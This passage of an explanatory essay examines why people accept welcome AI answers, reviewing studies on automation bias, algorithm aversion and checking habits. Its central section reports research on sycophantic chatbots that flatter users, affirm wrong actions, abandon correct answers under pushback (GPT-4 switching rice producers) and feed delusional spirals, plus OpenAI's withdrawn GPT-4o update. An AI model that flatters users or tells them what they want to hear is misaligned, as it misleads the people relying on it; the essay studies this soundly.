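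Fairness ratings could still help predict which decisions people challenge. Suppose an algorithm wrongly passes 50 workers and wrongly fails 50, and that 30 of those it wrongly fails complain but none of those it wrongly passes do. If the company corrects every mistake it hears about, 50 mistaken passes and 20 mistaken fails will remain. As a group, the workers would be checking unfavourable decisions more than favourable ones, which would distort the company's picture of its algorithm even if each worker acted sensibly. Wang and colleagues warn that companies that assess fairness through user feedback need to allow for the effect of favourable outcomes.

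None of the experiments on AI advice described so far both randomised which answer would pay the user and recorded whether the user checked the AI's advice.

#### Good news from an algorithm

People seem to enjoy good news less when it comes from an algorithm. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues) reports ten studies of how consumers react when a company accepts or rejects them, for example after an application. People reacted less positively to an acceptance when an algorithm had made the decision than when a human had. Who made the decision mattered less for rejections. Managers had predicted a different pattern.

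To explain this, an earlier version of the paper argues that people find it easier to see a favourable decision as reflecting on themselves if a human made it. An applicant can tell herself that the person who accepted her saw something special in her, which is harder to believe of a formula. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms*, Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, adds that people protect their self-worth after bad news by blaming the decision-maker, whether human or machine.

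These studies varied whether the decision was welcome and whether a human or a machine made it. They suggest that people are less indulgent towards welcome output when it comes from a machine, at least for decisions that reflect on them. But the studies measured how warmly people reacted, and someone can believe good news without being very pleased by it. The tenant also gets no credit for what clause 14 says, so she has less reason to care whether a human or a chatbot tells her about it.

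### Whether AI advice reduces motivated reasoning

If people regard AI as impartial, its advice might reduce motivated reasoning, because they would find it harder to reject an unwelcome answer from an AI than from a person with something at stake. When a landlord tells a tenant that she can't leave early, she can dismiss this because he wants her rent. She can't dismiss a chatbot's answer for that reason, since it gains nothing if she stays.

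Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a similar hope among public bodies, which have adopted algorithms partly because algorithms are supposed to be neutral. But the researchers predicted that algorithms would make selective adherence worse. An official may feel less responsible for a decision when a machine seems to be in charge, or may treat an apparently objective score as permission to act on a prejudice.

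If AI reduces motivated reasoning, the gap between how often people accept advice that suits them and advice that doesn't should be smaller when the advice comes from an AI than when the same advice comes from a person. If AI makes people feel permitted to act on their biases, the gap should be larger.

The school board experiments allow a rough test, if advice that matches the stereotype is treated as the advice that suits people. In the second experiment, the gap was 1.0 percentage point for the algorithm and 6.7 for the consultants. A smaller gap for the algorithm would be expected if algorithms reduced bias, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147). An approximate 95 per cent interval, calculated from the published percentages, runs from a gap 14 points smaller with the algorithm to one 3 points larger. Among the civil servants, the gaps were almost the same, at −3.2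 points for the algorithm and −3.6 for the consultants. The results therefore do not support the idea that algorithms make selective adherence worse, and they are only very weak evidence that algorithms might reduce it.

Other comparisons of human and AI advice also give the hypothesis little support. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice that agreed with people's first judgement made them more certain. When people heeded the advice, they used it similarly whether they thought it came from an AI or from their peers. The studies by Yalcin and colleagues fit the hypothesis better, since good news from an algorithm pleased people less than good news from a person, and so they may have been less tempted to accept it. But the argument from impartiality is mainly about bad news, and people reacted to bad news in much the same way whether an algorithm or a person delivered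 it.

Unlike the landlord, the consultants and peers in these comparisons had no obvious stake. If AI helps mainly by removing the excuse that an adviser is biased, it should help most when people would suspect the human adviser of bias. A better test would give tenants the same unwelcome answer from their landlord, an independent lawyer or a chatbot. If they accepted it about equally often from the lawyer and the chatbot, and less often from the landlord, the benefit would come from impartiality rather than from using a machine.

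People could also find a welcome answer more persuasive when it comes from an AI that seems impartial. Suppose they accept 80 per cent of a human adviser's welcome answers and 50 per cent of the unwelcome ones, but 90 per cent of an AI's welcome answers and 80 per cent of its unwelcome ones. The gap is 10 points with the AI instead of 30, so motivated reasoning appears weaker. But if the errors are plausible enough to be accepted as often as correct answers, people also catch fewer of the AI's errors, both welcome and unwelcome.

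The argument also depends on the AI giving the same answer to someone who hoped for the opposite. A fixed scoring formula may do that, but chatbots that tend to agree with their users do not.

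## Sycophantic AI that supplies the wanted answer

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The tenant and her landlord can ask a sycophantic chatbot about the same lease and both get the answer they hoped for. This problem is separate from the tenant's own bias, which affects which answers she checks. A sycophantic chatbot will give her too many mistaken yeses even if she checks every answer equally often. If she checks only the noes, she will miss mistaken yeses even from a chatbot whose answers don't depend on her wishes.

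### Agreeing with beliefs and agreeing with wishes

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when it is inappropriate, meaning that the AI endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction or qualification. This excludes agreement with a user who is right, such as telling a tenant that clause 14 of the lease lets them leave when it does.

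A model's answer may match what the user believes or what she wants. Suppose the tenant hopes to leave but writes, "I suppose I'm stuck here until the lease ends." The model will answer that she is stuck if it echoes her stated belief, or that she can leave if it gives the answer she hopes for.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirming users themselves, including their actions and self-image. In the paper's example, someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's statement but is probably what the user wanted to hear. Most earlier tests measured whether models agreed with users' stated claims, so they show models reinforcing what people believe, which may not be what they hope is true.

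### How training on human ratings favours agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward errors that raters overlook, and it can also reward agreement if raters prefer answers that match their views. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants for this tendency to agree. All five praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They also often abandoned correct answers when a user objected. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. After the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and named India.

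To see whether human ratings could be the cause, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. The researchers then estimated

Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight people seem to give that feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But people also preferred truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

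Even a slight preference among raters for agreement could have a large effect on a model. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 56 times out of 100 when two answers are otherwise equally good. A model trained to give whichever answer scores higher would agree every time. But training also rewards other qualities, some of which work against agreement. When Sharma and colleagues selected answers more strongly for predicted human approval, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

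In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The few users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

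Users may also approve of conversations that harm them. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its AI model Claude. In rare cases, the conversations undermined users' ability to make decisions, and those users at first rated them positively.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a team at Meta, doubt that raters simply prefer agreement. They examined three datasets of human choices between AI answers, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. An AI grader scored how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

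| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (used by Sharma and colleagues) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement mainly where it was deserved, whereas in Chatbot Arena they favoured it most when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. This suggests that the risk depends on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge. Even sensible ratings could make a model sycophantic. If users in the training data are usually right, agreeing with them usually earns a good score, and the model may keep agreeing when they are wrong.

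Sycophancy can also come from what a model is told about its user. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A chatbot that has stored the tenant's plans to move can therefore tailor its answer to those plans as well as to her wording.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic grader to check for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. The grader found it in 9 per cent of all the conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as the previous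 version. The grader was also a Claude model, so these figures are less independent than the others.

How a chatbot responds to pushback matters for wishful acceptance because people tend to question answers they dislike. If a sycophantic chatbot correctly answers no and the tenant asks "Are you sure?", it may wrongly change its answer to yes.

### What agreeable answers do to people

Cheng and colleagues report in *Science* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, a figure that appears to be an average of three differences in percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans affirmed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and models did so 48 percentage points more often. The models also affirmed 51 per cent of Reddit forum writers whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong, and 47 per cent of statements about harmful actions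 such as faking a supervisor's signature.

The comparison partly reflects how the researchers chose the material. They picked Reddit posts that readers had condemned, which set the human rate at zero, so the models could only score as more approving. The rates also leave out replies that neither affirmed nor rejected the action, which for general advice were about 70 per cent of the typical model's replies.

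The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the other, they described a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with an AI model that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. All participants rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much the affirming replies changed the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with the critical ones.

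| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read critical replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read affirming ones. Yet participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the affirming AI more and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it.

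Affirming replies had about the same effect on how right people felt whether their style was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Labelling a reply as written by an AI did not reduce its influence, although participants who believed the label trusted the reply less than those who believed a person had written it. Many participants described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The replies had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective, although people may also call an adviser objective because they agree with it.

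A stronger label may not help either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,800 people discussed a dispute of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. Some saw a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw the same warning plus a description of the harm sycophancy can do. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its effect on them.

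#### Objections to the experiments

The main weakness of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues is the lack of a neutral AI. They compared affirming replies with disapproving ones, so the differences could come from affirmation making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) argues that affirmation and challenge may have separate effects. Its studies therefore compare a sycophantic AI with an impartial one that presents several perspectives, and two of them add an AI that challenges the user.

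Cheng and colleagues also note that Reddit's verdicts may reflect one community's norms, although paid online workers gave similar judgements. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the affirming AI answered them correctly and the disapproving one misled them.

The experiments varied the answer but did not vary or measure how much participants hoped to be in the right. People discussing their own conflicts presumably cared more than people imagining someone else's, yet the affirming replies influenced them less. This suggests that agreeable advice can persuade people who have little stake in it. It doesn't rule out wishful thinking, because people know more about their own conflicts and the live chats differed from the written replies in other ways. Participants also had nothing to check the advice against, unlike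 a tenant who has her lease.

### An assistant told to be objective

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, another to be mildly agreeable, and a third to be agreeable even at the expense of the facts. The fourth had no special instructions, so the comparison included the model's ordinary behaviour.

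The four versions did equally well on general knowledge, answering 53 to 54 per cent of questions correctly. But when a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version gave correct final answers to 81.9 per cent of questions, the ordinary one to 59.6 per cent, the mildly agreeable one to 44.7 per cent and the strongly agreeable one to 8.7 per cent. In another test, the researchers described the same conflict from each side. The strongly agreeable version told both people that they were in the right in 62.7 per cent of cases, compared with 24.6 per cent for the ordinary version and 19.4 per cent for the objective one.

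The researchers assigned each of 200 people to one of the four versions and had them discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week. On a five-point scale, the objective version scored 3.66 for respect and the strongly agreeable one scored 4.47. Participants were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any other, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. They rated the ordinary version about as highly as the agreeable ones, possibly because it was already fairly sycophantic.

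People changed their opinions in about 37 per cent of discussions, whichever version they talked to. They became less confident in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 per cent of those with the ordinary one. The difference in confidence is uncertain, because the overall difference among the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes (p = 0.056). It also does not show that people's judgement improved, because the policies had no correct answer to measure confidence against.

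Naveed and Fain cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it. They measured people's opinions and confidence, but not what people wanted to be true. In a second study, 198 people used one of the four versions to get feedback on their emails, and there was no detectable difference in the quality of the final drafts. Agreeable feedback may do little harm on a task people can already do well.

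### Why selected evidence misleads an unbiased person

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly and has no preference about the answer. The tenant who gave herself a 70 per cent chance of being able to leave assumed that the chatbot was right 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer was true. If it actually says yes in 95 per cent of cases where the lease allows exit and in 60 per cent of cases where it doesn't, a yes should leave her 79 per cent sure that she can leave, but she will be 90 per cent sure. A no should leave her 77 per cent sure that she can't, but she will be only 63 per cent sure. If she doesn't know that the chatbot leans towards yes, she will trust its welcome answers too much and its unwelcome ones too little.

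Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give a general version of this argument. A person has some evidence, d₀, and forms a hypothesis, h*, which she tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would reply with evidence drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic one replies with evidence, d₁, of the kind one would expect if h* were true. The person takes this for ordinary evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over all the hypotheses people might have put forward and all the replies they might have received,

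E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

On average, therefore, people's beliefs don't change, but each person becomes surer of the hypothesis she stated. If seven of ten tenants think they can leave early and three think they can't, a chatbot that agrees with each of them will make all ten more confident, and they will still be split seven to three.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a number puzzle. They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a rule, which the participants had to guess. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from a chatbot. Many people first guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. A chatbot that replies with 8-10-12 fits that guess, while 2-8-14 shows that it is wrong. Neither reply is false, because both sequences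 follow the true rule.

| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Another group used a chatbot that was told to praise their thinking but given no instructions about the sequences, and 11.8 per cent found the rule. A chatbot that selects the evidence may therefore do harm even without flattery.

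Some of the comparisons in the table are less certain than they appear. The difference in discovery between sequences that fit the guess and sequences that contradicted it could be due to chance. In the group with random sequences, 16.1 per cent of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The ordinary chatbot may also have treated a guess as a request for another example of it, which is a different fault from sycophancy. Participants had a prior belief in their guess but no reason to hope that it was right.

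#### When users know about the sycophancy

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations and defined a delusional spiral as one in which a user grows ever more confident of something false. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot has two facts it could mention. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the user's opinion.

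Suppose a user states a false opinion to a sycophantic chatbot, which replies each time with one of two true facts and cannot invent any. An impartial chatbot would give her a fact that supports her opinion 40 per cent of the time. The sycophantic one can give her a supporting fact whenever at least one of the two supports it, which happens 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent, of the time. If she thinks it picked the fact at random, each supporting fact multiplies the odds she gives her opinion by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Starting from an even chance, she will be 99 per cent sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more true facts for it than against it.

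Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each degree of sycophancy. When the chatbot always agreed and could invent facts, half the users became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made this less common but did not eliminate it.

Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how sycophantic, were misled much less often, though some still were. A chatbot that selected true facts misled this group more than one that made up facts, perhaps because selection is harder to detect.

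Users who understand a chatbot well should rarely become nearly certain of something false. If an undecided user follows Bayes' rule and correctly expects how sycophancy varies among chatbots, she has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of a falsehood. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small rate affects many people when a billion use chatbots.

### Supposed discoveries

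Chandra and colleagues developed their model to explain cases like that of Allan Brooks, who came to believe after long conversations with a chatbot that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. They cite the Human Line Project, which has counted almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. Another case is that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who thought he was trapped in a false universe.

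If a chatbot selects its points because they favour the idea a user has just described, a hundred replies are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. Someone in Brooks's position may still treat each reply as fresh support for his idea. Asking the same chatbot whether the idea is sound does not help much either.

Initial doubt can delay a person's false confidence in an idea without preventing it. Suppose he knows that amateurs rarely make fundamental discoveries and gives his idea a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If each supporting point multiplies his odds by 1.5, as in the simulation, he needs 29 more points for the idea than against it to become 99 per cent sure, compared with 12 if he had started undecided. If 64 of every 100 points support the idea, this takes about 100 replies.

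This calculation holds only if he keeps proposing the idea while he still thinks it is probably wrong. The simulated users state each opinion about as often as their confidence in it warrants, so a doubtful user mostly states doubts, and the chatbot supports those. A person who hopes for a discovery may keep asking about it despite his doubts. Wanting the idea to be true could therefore start a spiral by influencing what he asks, even if he weighs every reply without bias.

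Desire may also affect how he weighs the replies. Being told of a great discovery is flattering, and Thaler's participants were more inclined to believe messages that flattered their performance. Brooks and Torres both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but carried on. Chandra and colleagues point out that even an ideal reasoner who suspects sycophancy can be misled, so wishful thinking may not be the reason.

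These cases can't show how much of the belief came from desire and how much from selected evidence. That would require comparing Brooks with someone who had the same conversations about an idea they had no wish to prove. The known cases are also the ones that went badly enough for someone to report, so they don't show how many people took a similar idea to a chatbot and dropped it.

### Sycophancy and unequal checking together

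The earlier count of surviving errors was based on equal error rates for wanted and unwanted answers. Suppose instead that a sycophantic chatbot gets 15 per cent of the 500 wanted answers wrong and 5 per cent of the 500 unwanted ones. It still makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers, so a test of its overall accuracy would show no change. The user again checks 20 per cent of the wanted answers and 60 per cent of the unwanted ones.

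| | Wanted answers | Unwanted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 75 | 25 |
| Errors she catches | 15 | 15 |
| Errors that survive | 60 | 10 |

Of the 70 surviving errors, 60 are welcome. The chatbot makes three times as many welcome errors as unwelcome ones, and she is twice as likely to miss a welcome error, so six times as many survive. A real sycophantic chatbot would probably also give more wanted answers than unwanted ones, which would widen the gap.

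Equal checking would not remove the imbalance. If she checked 40 per cent of both kinds, which takes the same 400 checks, she would miss 45 welcome errors and 15 unwelcome ones. If she reversed her habit and checked 60 per cent of the wanted answers and 20 per cent of the unwanted ones, she would miss 30 welcome errors and 20 unwelcome ones, or 50 in all instead of 70. But she would have to know that the chatbot favoured her wishes, and many participants who talked to an affirming AI thought it was objective.

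## What makes people check welcome answers

A remedy can make someone check more answers overall while she still checks welcome answers less often than unwelcome ones. In the earlier count of surviving errors, a user checked 20 per cent of 500 welcome answers and 60 per cent of 500 unwelcome ones, and 10 per cent of each kind were wrong. The table shows what happens if she checks 50 per cent more often, or if she makes the same number of checks but divides them equally between the two kinds.

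| | Answers checked | Welcome errors missed | Unwelcome errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual habit (20% and 60%) | 400 | 40 | 20 |
| Half as many checks again (30% and 90%) | 600 | 35 | 5 |
| Same number, divided equally (40% and 40%) | 400 | 30 | 30 |

Extra checks remove a third of her mistakes, but welcome errors then outnumber the others seven to one instead of two to one. Dividing the checks equally leaves her with just as many mistakes, but they no longer favour the answers she hoped for. Most experiments test ways of getting people to check more, and their participants have no reason to hope for a particular answer.

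### Partners, training and reminders

In the second experiment of her NASA report, Skitka tested three remedies at once. The 144 students flew simulated flights like those in the first experiment, with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Forty-eight flew alone and the rest worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch the gauges and the map and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

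In training, one group of students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group learned that they had to check them. A third group learned that they had to check, and also learned what omission and commission errors are, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

On average, students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and none of the remedies made a detectable difference. Training did affect commission errors. Students who had learned about the errors followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 among those who had learned only that they must check and 3.84 among those who had learned that they could check. Neither a partner nor the word "Verify" had a detectable effect on commission errors.

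Telling students to check therefore did little unless they also learned what goes wrong when people don't. Even students who had learned this followed more than two-fifths of the wrong instructions. The training may have failed to reduce omission errors because students can check a wrong instruction but have nothing to check when an announcement is missing. A tenant who has learned to look up every clause the chatbot cites could still miss a cleaning charge it never mentions.

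In the published account of the crew experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and follow wrong instructions. Partners may not have helped because each left the watching to the other. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. If the tenant and her boyfriend read the chatbot's answer together, each may assume the other has read the lease.

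### Having to answer for mistakes

People might check more if they expect to be held accountable for their mistakes. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tested this with two groups of participants in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins lists that experiment among the successes in a university thesis, but notes that there is little research on accountability when people work with machines.

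*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a small experiment in which 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found, however, that requiring professional pilots to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had made them so, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But this finding came from an analysis after the experiment, and the feeling may not have caused the checking, since careful pilots probably both feel responsible and check their instruments. The pilots also tended to remember cues that they had expected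 but that had not appeared, so asking people whether they checked is a poor way to hold them to account.

Whether having to justify a decision reduces wishful acceptance depends a lot on who asks for the justification. If the tenant has to justify her decision to a boyfriend who also wants to move, he will probably question a "no" from the AI more than a "yes". A brother who has promised to lend her the money for any penalty has more reason to question the "yes". Timing may matter too, since Tetlock's participants judged better only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves.

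### Warnings about errors

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated, and a simulated AI recommended a classification for each one. The AI classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly and got the other ten wrong, all of which had the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. The table shows how often participants also got those ten wrong.

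| | No warning | Learned that the AI was 80% correct | Learned that the AI was 20% wrong, or could err | Worked without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (175 people) | 29% | 20% | 13% | |
| Second experiment (198 people) | 30% | | 17% | |
| Third experiment (243 people) | 35% | | 32% | 4% |

Vicente and Matute recommend telling people how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. The evidence is thin, because the difference between 13 and 20 per cent could easily be due to chance. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warning clearly helped in the second experiment but made no detectable difference in the third while the AI was on. People who worked without the AI got only 4 per cent of these samples wrong, so nearly all the errors in the other groups came from following the AI.

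Noticing that the AI makes mistakes was evidently not enough to stop people from following it. In the third experiment, more than 80 per cent of the participants who used the AI said they had noticed errors in its recommendations, whether or not they had seen the warning.

The researchers then switched the AI off and gave everyone more samples. On samples of the kind the AI had got wrong, people who had seen the warning made errors 15 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had used the AI without a warning and 6 per cent for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from learning the AI's mistake, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this benefit is uncertain too.

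A general warning applies to every answer, and a hopeful reader can agree with it while making an exception for the answer she is reading. Labels that warned of sycophancy changed what people thought of a chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Someone who sees an AI's answer first may never work out her own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

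| When the AI named the wrong ingredient | Agreed with the AI | Named the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion at once | 64% | 8% |
| Decided first, waited or clicked | 48% | 27% |
| Had no AI | | 49% |

The delayed designs reduced overreliance, but people without any AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Over all the meals, participants named the right ingredient about equally often with the delayed designs (57 per cent) as with immediate suggestions (56 per cent), and less often without AI (42 per cent). Participants also tended to make more mistakes on the AI's wrong suggestions when they liked and trusted the system more. Those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most from the delayed designs. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got the whole replacement right rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the rest, it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which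 could be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three delayed designs, so deciding before seeing the AI's answer may have worked no better than a pause. Even so, later papers often cite this experiment as evidence for deciding first.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had participants in Spain read witness testimony and judge whether defendants were guilty. The researchers varied only whether participants saw an AI's assessment before or after making their own judgement. Wrong assessments made participants' judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessment first.

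The experiment imitated RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its prediction first, then press a button to confirm or change it. They disagree with it 3.2 per cent of the time, although only about 18 per cent of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend.

Deciding first also makes people resist good advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Those who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so they missed some correct answers by resisting it. With so few radiologists, the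 size of these effects is uncertain.

Guo and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted risks with AI advice. Deciding before seeing the advice can bring people's reliance on the AI closer to the ideal level without helping them tell when it is the better judge. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made their own estimates moved them, on average, about halfway towards an AI's, whether this made them more accurate or less. The main problem in wishful acceptance is that people follow an AI when they should not, so changing only how often they follow it may not help much.

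Deciding first could make matters worse for the tenant. She hasn't read her lease, so her first judgement will rest on vague memories and on wanting to move. People often discount advice that is far from their first judgement (*Annie, Are You Okay?*, 2026), so if she has written "I can probably leave", she is likely to accept a yes more readily than a no. She would do better to read the lease before forming a view, though she would then need the chatbot less.

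In many experiments on AI advice, including the one in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants give their own judgement before they see the advice. If doing so makes people more resistant to the advice, these experiments may understate how readily people follow a chatbot they consult first.

### Showing how sure the AI is

A chatbot could show its own uncertainty so users know which answers to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people, who each answered eight hard medical questions. Everyone saw the same AI answers, half of them wrong, and could open the links in an answer or search the web. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each step in a diagram of the reasoning, and one saw the less certain words shaded red.

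People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty scores (73 against 67 per cent). The diagram did not change how often people agreed, but those who saw it searched the web for fewer of the questions (25 per cent, against 34 per cent in the group without scores) and clicked on fewer links. Accuracy was between 62 and 66 per cent in all four groups, with no significant differences.

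People who saw the diagram searched the web for 34 per cent of the questions the AI got wrong, but only 16 per cent of those it got right. The group without scores showed no significant difference. So the diagram may have helped people choose when to search while making them search less overall. The researchers think the model's overconfidence and the difficulty of the questions may explain why accuracy didn't improve.

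Hope could still affect how someone reads a confidence score. A tenant may accept a yes that the chatbot is 75 per cent sure of, but take the same score on a no as a reason to keep looking. The score would have to come with a rule, such as reading the lease whenever the score is below 95 per cent.

### Fixing the check in advance

The tenant can decide how she will check the chatbot's answer before she sees it. Before asking, she could write down that a mistake either way could cost her at least $2,000, so she will read the lease whether the chatbot says yes or no, and won't stop until she has read every clause about notice, consent or fees.

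Each part of the rule prevents a different excuse. She has already estimated how much a mistake would cost, so she can't tell herself after getting a yes that her easygoing landlord would settle for less. She also can't stop at the two months' notice in clause 14 and miss the words about consent, because she has said which clauses she will read.

The idea of deciding how to check an answer before seeing it comes from scientific practice. In *Blind analysis* (2015), MacCoun and Perlmutter recommend that researchers hide their results from themselves until they have decided how to analyse the data. Otherwise, researchers tend to hunt for mistakes when a result looks wrong and stop when it looks right. The experiments on AI advice have not compared rules people set before seeing an answer with checks they choose afterwards.

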